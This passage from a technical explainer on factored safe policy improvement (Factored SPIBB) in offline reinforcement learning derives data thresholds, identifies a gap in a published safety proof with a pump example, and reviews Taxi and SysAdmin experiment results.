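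The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. If each of the steel plant's twenty yes-or-no variables has three parents, the tables have 20 × 2³ = 160 rows for each action. With four actions that makes 640 rows, whereas a tabular model has 4.2 million state-action pairs. However, each additional parent doubles the size of a variable's table, so a variable that depends on all twenty needs a row for every state, as in a tabular model.

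The model makes two assumptions. One is that each variable's next value depends only on its parents and the action. The other is that, given the current state and action, the next values are independent of one another. The probability of a whole next state is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(s′ᵢ | D(s, a, Xᵢ))

Here s′ᵢ is the next value of variable Xᵢ, and D(s, a, Xᵢ) is a label for everything about the current state and action that affects that value. Simão and Spaan take D, the dependency function, from Strehl's *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (2007). State-action pairs with the same label for a variable share a component, which is the distribution of that variable's next value. For the first room, a label might be "T₁ = 18, T₂ = 20, first heater on", which is the same for all ten values of T₃.

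Kearns and Koller used components to make learning faster. They assumed the learner has the diagram but not the probabilities, since people often understand what influences what in a system without being able to quantify it. They proved that the number of steps their algorithm needs to achieve near-optimal results depends on the number of table entries, not the number of states. Strehl proved an equivalent result in a more general setting.

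### Counting records for each component

Estimating a component takes two counters. For a variable Xᵢ and a label j, n(j) is the number of records whose state and action have that label. The other counter, n(x, j), is the number of those records in which Xᵢ then took the value x. The estimate is

P̂(x | j) = n(x, j) / n(j)

Each record supplies a sample for every variable, so one recorded decision at the plant adds a sample to twenty components instead of to a single state-action pair.

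The counters need each label to belong to a single variable, both as Simão and Spaan print them and as *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) restates them. This is because n(j) adds up the matches for all variables, while n(x, j) counts matches for only one. If two machines shared a label and each stayed up in 90 of 100 records, n(j) would be 200, and the estimated probability of staying up would be 90/200 = 0.45 instead of 0.9. Including the variable's name in each label prevents this error.

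A state-action pair counts as known only if all its components have enough records:

n(D(s, a, Xᵢ)) ≥ mᵢ for every variable Xᵢ

where mᵢ is the threshold for that variable. A single component with too few records makes the whole pair unknown, however many records the others have.

Kearns and Koller used this distinction to guide exploration. When their algorithm reaches a state where some component of an action is unknown, it can take the action and collect another sample. A learner with a fixed log cannot collect more samples, so Simão and Spaan's Factored SPIBB bootstraps every unknown pair.

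### A prediction for a pair with no records

In a standard test problem, an administrator looks after a network of computers. Each machine is either up or down, and is more likely to fail when a machine connected to it is down. At each step the administrator can reboot one machine or wait.

For example, a deterministic baseline for two connected machines, A and B, might reboot B when both are down but wait when only B is down. The log would then contain no example of rebooting B while A is up, and tabular SPIBB would never choose that action.

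Suppose also that the success of a reboot doesn't depend on what either machine was doing beforehand. The model then needs two components to predict what would happen if the administrator rebooted B while A was up:

| Variable | Label | Where the records come from | Up at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | A up, B down, A not rebooted | Waiting while only B was down | 45 of 50 |
| Machine B | B rebooted | Rebooting B while both were down | 38 of 40 |

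The predicted probability that both machines will be up is 45/50 × 38/40 = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The model also gives 0.045 for only A being up, 0.095 for only B and 0.005 for neither. With a threshold of 30 records for each component, the state-action pair is known even though its count N(s, a) is zero. With a threshold of 45, it would be unknown because machine B's component has only 40 records.

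The predicted value of 0.855 has sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the two sets of records are independent.

Choosing the action also requires knowing its reward, and the log has no reward for this state-action pair either. Simão and Spaan assume that the reward function is known, which is reasonable when the organisation defined the reward itself. They note that the method could also handle an unknown reward if it is a sum of parts that each depend on a few variables. For example, the administrator might earn one point for each machine that is up and lose a fixed number of points for each reboot. The log would then contain evidence about every part of the reward, even though it doesn't record the total for this pair.

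### What can be missing from the log

In the two-machine example, the baseline never took the action in this state but did take it in others. The model can still predict the action's effect here if the log contains a matching record for each variable. Simão and Spaan loosely describe a match as a state in which the variable itself has the same value. Simão's thesis correctly requires all of the variable's parents to have the same values.

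This condition can fail even if the action is common in the log. Suppose a thermostat turns on the first room's heater exactly when T₁ is below 18 degrees. The log then has no record of the heater running at 20 degrees. The first room's next temperature depends on its current one, so records from colder states can't be used to predict the heater's effect at 20 degrees, whatever the values of T₂ and T₃.

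If the baseline is deterministic, a factored model can therefore predict an untried action only where the baseline's choice depended on something that doesn't affect the action's outcome. The rule for rebooting B qualifies because it depended on whether A was down, which doesn't affect whether B's reboot succeeds.

The log may also lack a combination of actions that were each tried separately. Suppose a second technician joins the administrator, so that they can reboot machines A and B in the same step. The log contains reboots of each machine alone, but none of both together. The model can multiply the two success rates to predict how often both reboots succeed, if the effect on each machine depends only on the command sent to that machine. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Planning Under Uncertainty*, describe such actions, whose parts each affect only some of the variables.

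By the same reasoning, the model can make predictions for a state that never occurred if the log contains matching records for each variable separately.

Predictions for new combinations depend heavily on the diagram being right. If both machines share a circuit breaker that trips when they restart together, each machine's next status depends on both commands. A diagram without arrows from each command to the other machine's status would lead to a confident but wrong prediction. The mistake couldn't show up in the log, because the log contains no double reboot.

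A factored model cannot predict an action's own effect if the data contain no record of it. For example, if nobody has ever reinstalled machine A's operating system, the component for A after a reinstallation has n(j) = 0. Its estimate is therefore 0/0, and records of other actions cannot replace the missing data.

The data may still provide good evidence about what would happen to B in the meantime. Factored SPIBB doesn't use this evidence, because the missing component for A is enough to make the pair unknown. Schnitzer and colleagues' method does use it. Like the robust tabular methods, their method plans for the worst plausible model, but it sets a range of plausible distributions for each component. With no samples for A's component, the range includes every distribution for A's next status, while B's range stays as narrow as its records justify.

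The one exception is when the person who builds the model declares that the unrecorded action has the same effect as a recorded one. Suppose staff have always rebooted machine A by hand, and a new remote command is meant to do the same thing. If the two actions have the same label for every variable, the manual reboots count as records of the remote one. An engineer has to judge whether the two are really equivalent, since the log contains no evidence about it.

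### Sharing records between actions

The prediction of 0.855 used records of waiting to estimate what would happen to A while B rebooted. Whether a model can do this depends on how it represents actions.

The dependency function in the 2019 paper takes the action as an input and can return the same label for several actions. For machine A, waiting and rebooting B can share a label made up of "A not rebooted" and the current status of both machines. All records with that label then contribute to one estimate.

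Many other models have a separate network for each action, so records of waiting improve only the network for waiting. Simão's thesis uses this form, with separate parents and counters for every action. Jonsson and Barto (2007) point out in *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* that choosing an action in such a model also means choosing which network to collect data for.

With one network per action, the model can't make the two-machine prediction. All 50 records with A up and B down go to the network for waiting. The network for rebooting B gets only records in which A was down, and these don't show whether A would stay up. One of the two components therefore has no data, so the state-action pair is unknown.

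The same difficulty arises with the three rooms. Suppose the first heater has never run in a particular state. The second room's next temperature depends on T₁, T₂ and T₃, so no record from another state has the same values for all three parents. A separate network for the first heater therefore has no data for the second room in this state, and its prediction is incomplete. Pooling data across values of T₃ helps predict the first room's temperature but not the second's.

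A dependency function can solve this if the first heater doesn't warm the second room directly within one step. The second room's label then leaves out the first heater. Records from the same state with the first heater off can supply the missing component, as long as the second heater's setting matches.

Sharing components between actions also reduces the number to estimate. In a ring of eight machines, each machine has two neighbours, and the administrator can reboot one machine or wait, which gives nine actions. A machine that isn't rebooted needs eight components, one for each setting of its parents (itself and its two neighbours). If a reboot works equally well in every state, a rebooted machine needs only one. A separate network for each action then gives 520 components in total. If the dependency function instead assigns a machine the same components under every action that doesn't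 reboot it, the total falls to 72, or nine per machine.

The diagrams can also represent such sharing. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe a single network in which the action is one of the variables. This could make each table larger, because the action becomes an additional parent. They suggest storing each table as a decision tree, which can test whether the action was a reboot of this machine and treat all other actions alike.

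### When the next values are not independent

The product formula can fail even when every parent is correct and every component has plenty of data. Suppose machines A and B share a power supply that is as likely as not to fail during the next step. If it fails, both go down, and otherwise both stay up. Each machine has a probability of 0.5 of being up, so the product model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four possible next states:

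| Next state | True probability | Product model | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only A up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only B up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both down | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The errors add up to 1.0, and the largest possible difference between two distributions is 2. More data would bring the estimate for each machine closer to its correct value of 0.5, but it would not reduce this error, which comes from multiplying the two estimates. With three machines on the same supply the summed error is 1.5, and with ten it is 1.996.

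Two variables can often change together without violating the assumption. For example, two machines may both fail more often when the server room is hot. If the room's temperature is one of the current variables and a parent of both machines, their failures may well be independent given the temperature. The assumption fails when a shared cause acts during the step itself, as the power failure does, or is missing from the state.

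For two yes-or-no variables, the summed error is four times the size of the covariance between their next values. It can't be large if either variable rarely takes one of its values. In the earlier prediction, A had a probability of 0.9 of being up and B had 0.95. However A and B depend on each other, the probability that both are up must lie between 0.85 and 0.90, so the model's prediction of 0.855 is off by at most 0.045. But the probability that both are down could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, which is up to ten times the model's prediction of 0.005.

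How much this matters depends on the reward. If the administrator earns one point for each machine that is up, the product model gives the correct expected reward for the next step even in the power-supply example, since one machine is up on average in both columns. But if users need only one working machine, the product model gives a 0.75 chance of uninterrupted service, when the true chance is 0.5. It would overvalue any policy that relies on one machine as a backup for the other, and such a policy could easily be worse than the baseline.

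For state-action pairs that occur in the log, an analyst can detect dependence by comparing how often both machines were up with the product of their separate rates. In the power-supply example, the machines would agree in every record. If they were independent, the probability of twenty agreements in a row would be about one in a million. A pair that never occurred has no joint outcomes to compare, so the analyst can only check similar pairs and assume that the untried one behaves the same way.

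If B's next status depends on A's next status as well as on the current state, one can add an arrow between these two next-step variables, from A's to B's. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks include such arrows in their general form of the network. Kearns and Koller exclude them, and so does the product formula that Factored SPIBB uses.

The alternative is to merge the dependent variables into one, which Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe as giving up some of the factoring. A merged variable for A and B has four values instead of two, and its parents include those of both machines. The product formula then holds again, but estimating the merged variable requires records of both machines' outcomes together. Rebooting B while A is up would have the label "A up, B down, B rebooted", and the log contains no record with that label, so the merged model can't predict the outcome of this untried action.

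## What does factored safe policy improvement guarantee, and how much data does it need?

Factored SPIBB has the same form of guarantee as tabular SPIBB, but it requires a minimum number of records for each component instead of for each state-action pair. In a network of eight machines, this lowers the data requirement from about 87 million recorded steps to about 1 million. Under a newer bound, the tabular method would need only about 9.5 million, although the bound's proof is incomplete. The factored guarantee can also fail when the new policy reaches states that the baseline never visited.

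### The algorithm

Simão and Spaan adapted the strict version of SPIBB. Their algorithm also needs the dependency function and a threshold mᵢ for each variable, derived from the chosen ε and δ. It estimates every component, multiplies the estimates to get a full transition model, and bootstraps every state-action pair that has a component with fewer than mᵢ records. It then optimises the policy as strict SPIBB does. There is also a relaxed version but, as in the tabular case, it has no safety proof.

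The algorithm reduces the data needed but not the computation, because it still lists every state. With eight machines and nine actions, the model has 256 × 256 × 9 transition probabilities, or about 590,000, which is easy to handle. Thirty machines would have more than a billion states, so building the model and optimising the policy would be impractical even with enough logged data.

### From component errors to a threshold

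The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the transition distributions obtained by multiplying the component estimates. Simão and Spaan use Strehl's result that if every component has an error of at most ε/|X|, where |X| is the number of variables, then every transition distribution has an error of at most ε. As before, an error is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible outcomes.

This holds because we can replace the true components with the estimated ones one variable at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution over next states by at most that component's error, since the probabilities of the other variables' values still sum to 1. The total change is therefore at most the sum of the component errors.

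Suppose machine A has a true probability of 0.90 of being up at the next step and machine B has 0.95, while the estimates are 0.92 and 0.94. Adding the absolute differences for up and down gives component errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so the error of the product is at most 0.06. Adding the absolute differences over the four possible next states of the two machines gives an actual error of 0.04.

The bound is close to the actual error for some probabilities and loose for others. With eight machines and an error of 0.0125 in each component, the bound is 0.1. If every machine is almost certain to stay up and all the estimates are slightly too high, the actual error is 0.098. If every machine is equally likely to be up or down, the actual error is about 0.027.

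The next step is to limit the probability that a component's error exceeds ε/|X|. Simão and Spaan use the same concentration bound as the tabular method. For a variable with |dom| possible values and a component with n records, this probability is at most

2^|dom| · exp( −nε² / (2|X|²) )

The first factor is 4 for a yes-or-no variable. In the tabular version it is 2^|S|, which is 2²⁵⁶ for eight machines.

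Let |Q| be the total number of components. If each one has a probability of at most δ/|Q| of being too inaccurate, then the probability that any of them is too inaccurate is at most δ. Solving for n gives the threshold:

mᵢ = (2|X|²/ε²) log( |Q| 2^|dom| / δ )

This formula depends on the number of variables, the number of components and the number of values each variable can take. The number of states does not appear in it.

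The concentration bound assumes that the number of records is fixed in advance. Petrik and colleagues state this explicitly for the tabular case, assuming a given number of samples drawn directly from each state-action pair. In a log, however, the number of records depends on how earlier steps turned out. A simple fix is to require the bound to hold for every possible count from mᵢ upwards. This would roughly double the factored threshold in the example below, though more refined methods would increase it less. The figures that follow use the published formula.

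### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Simão and Spaan's theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy π meets the safe policy improvement criterion with

ζ = 4εVmax/(1−γ) − [ V̂(π) − V̂(πb) ]

This is the tabular formula, except that V̂ now refers to values in the factored model. Their argument so far covers only the immediate result of an action. They write that the rest of the proof is similar to the tabular one, and Simão gives no further detail in his thesis four years later.

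In the tabular proof, Laroche and colleagues treat a well-sampled action and the baseline's bootstrapped actions after it as one longer decision. The proof goes through these steps:

| Step of the tabular proof | Does it hold for a well-sampled pair with no direct records? |
|---|---|
| Every allowed policy corresponds to a way of choosing among these longer decisions | Yes |
| The log contains at least m examples of each longer decision, so its estimated outcome is accurate | No |
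| If every outcome is accurate, a policy's estimated value is within 2εVmax/(1−γ) of its true value | Yes, but it needs the previous step |
| Comparing the new policy with the baseline adds two such errors | Yes, but it also needs the second step |

In the tabular case, the second step holds because each record of the well-sampled action is part of a baseline trajectory, so the log also contains what happened afterward under the baseline.

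Factored SPIBB can count an action as well sampled in a state where the baseline never took it. The log then contains no sequence of decisions that includes that action in that state. The component estimates predict the next state accurately, but the policy may reach a state where the baseline's own action is bootstrapped and has no reliable estimate.

A small example shows that the theorem itself can fail in this situation. In a plant, two pumps feed one pipe. Starting a pump always works, and a running pump keeps running. The pipe holds while at most one pump is running, but if both are running, it bursts at the next step and stays burst. The reward is −1 per step, or −2 once the pipe has burst. The baseline picks one pump at random, starts it and then waits. It would also wait if both pumps were running, but this never happens under the baseline.

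The log has no record of starting pump 2 while pump 1 is running. It does have plenty of records for all three components:

| Variable | Label | Where the records come from | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | Running, no command | Waiting while pump 1 was running | Stays on |
| Pump 2 | Start command | Starting pump 2 while both were off | Turns on |
| Pipe | Intact, only pump 1 running | Waiting while pump 1 was running | Holds |

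All three predictions are correct, and Factored SPIBB can start the second pump. But the log has no records of the pipe with both pumps running, so every action in that state is bootstrapped and the new policy waits there, as the baseline would.

The model still needs a value for this state, but Simão and Spaan do not specify what should replace a missing estimate. In a later variant of the algorithm, Simão gives every next state a probability of zero, which amounts to assuming that the process ends there. The model then predicts no further costs after the second pump starts. With γ = 0.95, it values the baseline at −20 and a policy that starts both pumps at about −2.9, so the algorithm chooses to start both.

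In reality the pipe bursts, and the new policy is worth about −37.1. Suppose the log is large enough for ε = 0.001. Since Vmax is 40, the formula gives ζ ≈ 3.2 − 17.1 = −13.9, so the new policy should be better than the baseline by at least 13.9, but it is actually worse by 17.1. Tabular SPIBB avoids this mistake because the log has no records of starting pump 2 while pump 1 is running, so it keeps the baseline's probability of zero for that action.

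Assigning the lowest possible value to pairs without an estimate would prevent the failure in this example, but it would not help if the log contained a few records in which the pipe happened to hold. Suppose that running both pumps bursts the pipe in only 30% of steps, and that the log contains three steps with both pumps running. There is a 34% chance that the pipe held in all three. In that case, the estimated probability of a burst would be zero, and the algorithm would run both pumps whenever that looked more profitable.

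The problem is worse if the baseline is undefined in states it never reaches, as in the steel plant, because the new policy then has no baseline behavior to copy in those states.

The guarantee does hold if neither policy reaches a bootstrapped pair, because every transition the policies use then has an error of at most ε. If the rewards are known, each step adds at most γεVmax to the difference between a policy's true and estimated values, so the discounted total is at most γεVmax/(1−γ). Comparing two policies doubles this, so the first term of ζ becomes 2γεVmax/(1−γ), about half the published one. A user can check the condition by following both policies through the estimated model and looking for bootstrapped pairs. The policy in the pump example would fail this check because it reaches the state with both pumps running.

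### The data needed for eight machines

The ring of eight machines has 256 states and nine actions, which makes 2,304 state-action pairs. If all actions that leave a machine alone share components, each machine has nine components, so |Q| = 72.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the thresholds are:

Tabular: m = 200 × log(2,304 × 2²⁵⁶/0.05) ≈ 200 × 188.2 ≈ 37,600 records per pair

Factored: mᵢ = 12,800 × log(72 × 4/0.05) ≈ 12,800 × 8.66 ≈ 111,000 records per component

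The factored threshold is about three times as high because each component must be estimated eight times as accurately as the whole transition distribution. That accuracy requires 64 times as much data, and the smaller logarithm reduces this by a factor of only about 22.

The factored method needs less data because it pools records from many state-action pairs. Suppose the log covers all state-action pairs evenly. The tabular method then needs 37,600 records for each of 2,304 pairs, or about 87 million steps. The factored method needs 111,000 records for each of a machine's nine components, or about 1 million steps, since each step provides a record for one component of each of the eight machines. With 1 million steps, each state-action pair has only about 430 records, but each component combines the records of 256 pairs. An administrator who made one decision a minute would take about two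 years to collect this much data, compared with 165 years for the tabular method.

A model with a separate network for each action has 520 components instead of 72. Its threshold is about 136,000, and it needs about 9.8 million steps. Nearly all of the tenfold increase in steps comes from splitting the records between actions, since the threshold rises by less than a quarter.

Real logs cover components unevenly, and the rarest component determines how long the log must be before the method can rely on it for every action. If the administrator reboots a particular machine in only one of every 1,000 steps, the log must contain about 111 million steps for that component to reach its threshold. Other components may reach theirs much sooner, so the method can start changing other decisions before then.

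The threshold is also conservative. For a component with a success probability of 0.9, the average error after 111,000 records is about 0.0014, while the derivation allows 0.0125, nearly nine times as much. Part of this margin is necessary because the guarantee covers the worst of 72 estimates, rather than a typical one.

### A tighter bound for the tabular method

Comparing against the original tabular threshold exaggerates the factored method's advantage. That threshold is so high mainly because of the term 2^|S|, which Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) set out to remove in *More for Less*.

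They replace each transition with a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action can lead to any of four states. The first question is whether the process moves to state 1. If not, the second is whether it moves to state 2, and if not, the third decides between states 3 and 4. Each question has two possible answers, so the factor 2^|S| in the concentration bound becomes 2², or 4. The questions become extra states that take no time and give no reward, so every policy keeps its value.

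The number of questions is larger than the number of state-action pairs, but there are at most |S|²|A| states in the transformed process, and this number appears only inside a logarithm. The threshold becomes

m = (2/ε²) log( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

The transformation takes place only in the proof. SPIBB itself runs on the original states, and a user only has to change the threshold.

For the eight machines, the new threshold is about 4,100 records per pair instead of 37,600. With even coverage, the total falls from 87 million steps to about 9.5 million. The factored method still needs less data, but by a factor of about 10 rather than 87. A model with a separate network for each action needs 9.8 million steps, so it no longer has an advantage.

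Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a version that replaces the general concentration bound with an interval from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. This version would lower the threshold for the eight machines to about 3,300.

These figures assume that the bound applies as stated, which the published proof does not establish. The proof always counts actions in the extra states as bootstrapped. Under Laroche and colleagues' definition, a decision must then continue through all the questions until it reaches an ordinary state, which may be any of the original |S| states. The proof nevertheless applies the concentration bound for two outcomes to this decision.

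If an action is equally likely to lead to any of 256 states, the average error in its estimated distribution after 4,100 records is about 0.20, twice the ε of 0.1 that the proof requires. The theorem could still be true, because errors for different next states may largely cancel when one computes a policy's value, but proving it would take a different argument.

Wienhöft and colleagues chose a threshold for standard SPIBB, calculated which lower thresholds would give the same ζ under the new bounds, and compared the resulting policies over 1,000 runs. On the 25-state grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. Results on two other benchmarks were similar. These results show that lower thresholds can work well, but they do not test the proof.

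The formula is also easy to copy incorrectly. Wienhöft and colleagues express the threshold in terms of the allowed loss:

m = 32Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) prints the formula for the number of records needed per state-action pair with ζ in place of ζ². This appears to be a misprint, since ζ² follows from the rest of the derivation. With 100 states, 4 actions, Vmax = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the original formula requires about 21 million records per pair, while the version with ζ requires 2.1 million.

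### How the comparison changes with size and structure

The factored method's advantage depends heavily on the size of the problem. The following table applies the three formulas to rings of different sizes, again with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and even coverage:

| Machines | State-action pairs | Original tabular bound | Tighter tabular bound | Factored bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 300,000 steps | 220,000 steps | 250,000 steps |
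| 8 | 2,304 | 87 million | 9.5 million | 1 million |
| 20 | 22 million | 3,200 trillion | 170 billion | 16 million |

With four machines, the factored method needs slightly more data than the tighter tabular bound, because combining records from only a few states does not make up for the extra accuracy that each component requires. With twenty machines, the factored method needs about one ten-thousandth as much, because both tabular bounds require a minimum number of records for every state-action pair, and the number of pairs more than doubles with each added machine.

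The number of parents matters just as much. In the ring, each machine has three. If each of eight machines had five parents, the factored method would need about 4.6 million steps. With six parents, it would need 9.8 million, slightly more than the tighter tabular bound. If every machine depended on all eight, it would need about 44 million, because the method could pool almost no data but would still have to estimate each component more accurately.

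### When the guarantee says nothing

All these figures use ε = 0.1, which sounds fairly accurate. Whether it leads to a useful guarantee depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the first term of ζ is

4 × 0.1 × Vmax / 0.01 = 40Vmax

The values of two policies can differ by at most 2Vmax. The estimated improvement has the same limit, so subtracting it lowers the theorem's bound on the loss by at most 2Vmax. After a million evenly spread steps, the bound is still at least 19 times the largest possible loss.

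The required data grows with 1/ε², so smaller errors quickly become expensive. For the eight machines with γ = 0.99:

| First term of ζ | Required ε | Factored bound | Tighter tabular bound | Original tabular bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40Vmax | 0.1 | 1 million steps | 9.5 million steps | 87 million steps |
| 2Vmax | 0.005 | 400 million | 3.8 billion | 35 billion |
| 0.1Vmax | 0.00025 | 160 billion | 1.5 trillion | 14 trillion |

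The guarantee first becomes informative in the second row, where 400 million steps would take about 760 years at one decision a minute. The third row is closer to what a manager would want. With that much data, the theorem rules out any loss relative to the baseline if the model predicts an improvement of 0.1Vmax. When neither policy reaches a bootstrapped pair, a smaller constant applies, which would cut the requirement to about a quarter, or 40 billion steps for the factored method.

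A shorter planning horizon helps more. With γ = 0.95, the factored method needs about 16 million steps to reduce the first term to 2Vmax and about 6.4 billion to reduce it to 0.1Vmax.

Higher confidence requires relatively little extra data. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the factored threshold by 45%, because δ appears inside the logarithm. Halving the allowed loss quadruples the threshold.

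For these reasons, researchers usually choose the threshold by experiment instead of calculating it, as Engelen and colleagues observe. Simão and Spaan used a threshold of 10 records per component in their tests on the ring. At that threshold, the formula gives ε ≈ 10.5, although the error in a transition distribution can never exceed 2.

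## What happened when tabular and factored methods were tested on the same data?

Simão and Spaan compared tabular and factored methods on two small simulated problems. In both, Factored SPIBB improved on the baseline with less data than tabular SPIBB, and when the baseline was deterministic, only the factored methods improved on it. However, in one of the problems, a factored learner with no safeguards did better than strict Factored SPIBB with just 50 trajectories. A later study of a simulated steel plant revealed practical difficulties that had not appeared in the small problems.

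### The test problems and the scoring

In Taxi, a standard test problem, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must collect a passenger from one of four stops and drop them at their destination. The state has four variables: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (one of the stops or the taxi) and the destination. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The six actions are the four moves, picking up and dropping off.

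The result of a move depends only on where the taxi is, so a factored model can pool records of that move across all 20 combinations of passenger location and destination. Dropping off a passenger is harder to factor because, under the usual rules, the result can depend on all four variables. Simão acknowledges that a dynamic Bayesian network is not the ideal structure for this problem.

The other problem, SysAdmin, is the ring of eight machines from the earlier calculations, with 256 states and nine actions. Trajectories lasted up to 200 steps in Taxi and 40 in SysAdmin, and the discount factor was 0.99.

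For the main tests, Simão and Spaan built each baseline from the best possible policy by adding randomness. They used a softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( Q*(s, a) / T )

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking the action and then deciding optimally, and T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. With T = 2, as in Taxi, an action worth 2 points less than the best one gets about 37% of the best one's probability. For SysAdmin they used T = 3. Every action has some chance of appearing in every state the baseline visits, so tabular SPIBB can eventually gather enough records to change the policy.

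Simão and Spaan ran six methods on each dataset: the strict and relaxed versions of SPIBB and the naive method, each with a tabular and a factored model. They estimated the value of every resulting policy by averaging 1,000 simulated runs. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times for each dataset size, from one trajectory to 10,000, and drew new datasets for each size instead of extending the smaller ones.

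They reported the mean score and the 1% quantile, the score that 99% of the repetitions exceed. With 1,000 repetitions, this is roughly the tenth-worst result. Laroche and colleagues had used a stricter measure, the average of the worst 1%. Disastrous scores from the nine worst policies would sharply lower that average but leave the quantile unchanged.

### Taxi with 50 trajectories

| Method | Mean | 1% quantile | Gain in mean over baseline |
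|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.91 | −27.09 | – |
| Naive, tabular | −16.43 | −27.24 | 9.48 |
| Strict SPIBB, tabular | −24.36 | −26.54 | 1.55 |
| Relaxed SPIBB, tabular | −16.60 | −19.70 | 9.31 |
| Naive, factored | 5.56 | −4.71 | 31.47 |
| Strict SPIBB, factored | −5.94 | −9.72 | 19.97 |
| Relaxed SPIBB, factored | −1.08 | −4.32 | 24.83 |

The baseline is the same policy in every repetition, so the gap of 1.2 points between its mean and its 1% quantile comes entirely from the randomness of the simulated runs. Differences of less than about a point between quantiles therefore mean little. The means are much more precise because each averages 1,000 repetitions.

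After 50 trajectories, strict tabular SPIBB had barely started to change the policy. Those trajectories contain at most 10,000 steps, an average of about three for each of the 3,000 state-action pairs, and the threshold in this test was 10. Strict Factored SPIBB gained about 13 times as much from the same trajectories, even though its threshold was 20.

The methods differed less in how much data they needed to beat the baseline. Strict Factored SPIBB needed 20 trajectories, its tabular counterpart needed 50, and the relaxed factored version needed only 5. Simão and Spaan describe the saving as potentially an order of magnitude, but for the strict versions in Taxi it was a factor of 2.5. The relaxed factored version needed a tenth as many trajectories as the strict tabular one, but those two methods differ in strictness as well as factoring.

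### The learner without safeguards

The naive factored learner beat strict Factored SPIBB by 11.5 points on average and by 5 points at the 1% quantile. It beat the relaxed version by 6.6 points on average, but the two were too close to separate at the 1% quantile. So with 50 trajectories, the safeguards reduced the average gain and did not measurably improve the 1% quantile.

Most of the gain in Taxi seems to have come from the factored model. SPIBB's restrictions reduced that gain, probably because pooling had already made the estimates good enough. In the simplest form of Taxi, where moves always succeed, a single record of a component is enough to estimate it correctly. A method that requires twenty records keeps copying the baseline's mistakes long after the model could have corrected them.

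The argument for the restrictions comes from the results on smaller datasets. With only a few trajectories, both naive learners produced policies worse than the baseline, while the SPIBB methods did not. Simão and Spaan could find how much data the naive learners needed to avoid this because they had a simulator and could draw thousands of datasets. Plant operators with a single log can't tell whether they already have that much data.

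The performance lost to the safeguards also disappears as data accumulates. In SysAdmin, the number of bootstrapped pairs under the factored methods fell quickly as the dataset grew from 20 to 200 trajectories. Once none were left, nothing restricted Factored SPIBB's choice of policy, so it performed as well as the naive factored learner.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Simão and Spaan set the SysAdmin thresholds at 50 records per state-action pair for the tabular methods and 10 per component for the factored ones. If the data covered everything evenly, the tabular methods would need 50 × 2,304 = 115,200 steps, or 2,880 trajectories, to stop bootstrapping. A factored model with a separate network for each action would need about 720 steps, or 18 trajectories. Some of this difference comes from the thresholds, but with a threshold of 10 the tabular methods would still need 576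 trajectories.

The overall pattern in SysAdmin resembled the one in Taxi, except that the relaxed versions differed much more from the strict ones.

### A baseline that always takes the second-best action

For their third experiment, Simão and Spaan kept the SysAdmin problem but replaced the baseline with a deterministic one. The new baseline took the action with the second-highest value in every state, so every state left room for improvement.

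No tabular method found a better policy than the baseline with any amount of data. The baseline takes one action in each of the 256 states, so at least 2,048 of the 2,304 state-action pairs can never appear in the log. The factored methods improved on the baseline. The average error of their estimated transition distributions fell to about 0.5, which is still large but was low enough for them to stop bootstrapping some of the pairs. The tabular error fell only slightly.

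It isn't enough for the better action to have plenty of data. If the baseline's own action is bootstrapped, strict SPIBB must copy its probability, which is 1, and nothing is left to give to any other action. The relaxed version treats that probability as an upper limit, so it can switch as soon as the alternative has enough data and a higher estimated value:

| Baseline's action | Better alternative | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
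|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data | Enough data | Can switch | Can switch |
| Enough data | Too little | Keeps baseline | Keeps baseline |
| Too little | Enough data | Keeps baseline | Can switch |
| Too little | Too little | Keeps baseline | Keeps baseline |

For example, the baseline might reboot machine 3 in a state where rebooting machine 6 would be better. Each action has eight relevant components, one per machine. If the model shares components between actions, six are the same for both, because neither action reboots those six machines. That leaves ten distinct components, and Strict Factored SPIBB can switch to the better action only if each has at least 10 records. If each action has a separate network, all sixteen components need that many records.

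The same restriction applies to random baselines, but less severely. Strict SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two of the state's actions are well sampled, while one can be enough for the relaxed version. In Taxi, relaxed tabular SPIBB gained six times as much as the strict version, and this difference in requirements probably explains much of the gap.

The deterministic test matters a great deal to the case for factored methods because many real rules are deterministic. It is also the test that the published safety proof supports least, since every action the new policy adopted was one the baseline had never taken in that state. SysAdmin is an easy setting for this test. Machines fail at random, so the log contains many combinations of working and failed machines, and a new policy is unlikely to reach states completely unlike those in the log. The second-best action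 presumably also varies from state to state, so the log would include reboots of every machine. A rule that used some action only under one narrow condition would leave much less data to pool.

### Thresholds chosen by experiment

For each problem, Simão and Spaan searched for the smallest thresholds at which the methods remained safe. Their finding that every SPIBB method was safe in Taxi is therefore partly a result of how they set the thresholds. Their comparison of data requirements is more convincing because they tuned the tabular and factored methods in the same way.

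The tuned values are roughly 750 to 11,000 times smaller than the theorems require. The right-hand column shows the proved thresholds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using the original tabular bound:

| Problem and method | Tuned threshold | Proved threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, tabular | 10 | 71,500 |
| Taxi, factored | 20 | about 40,000 |
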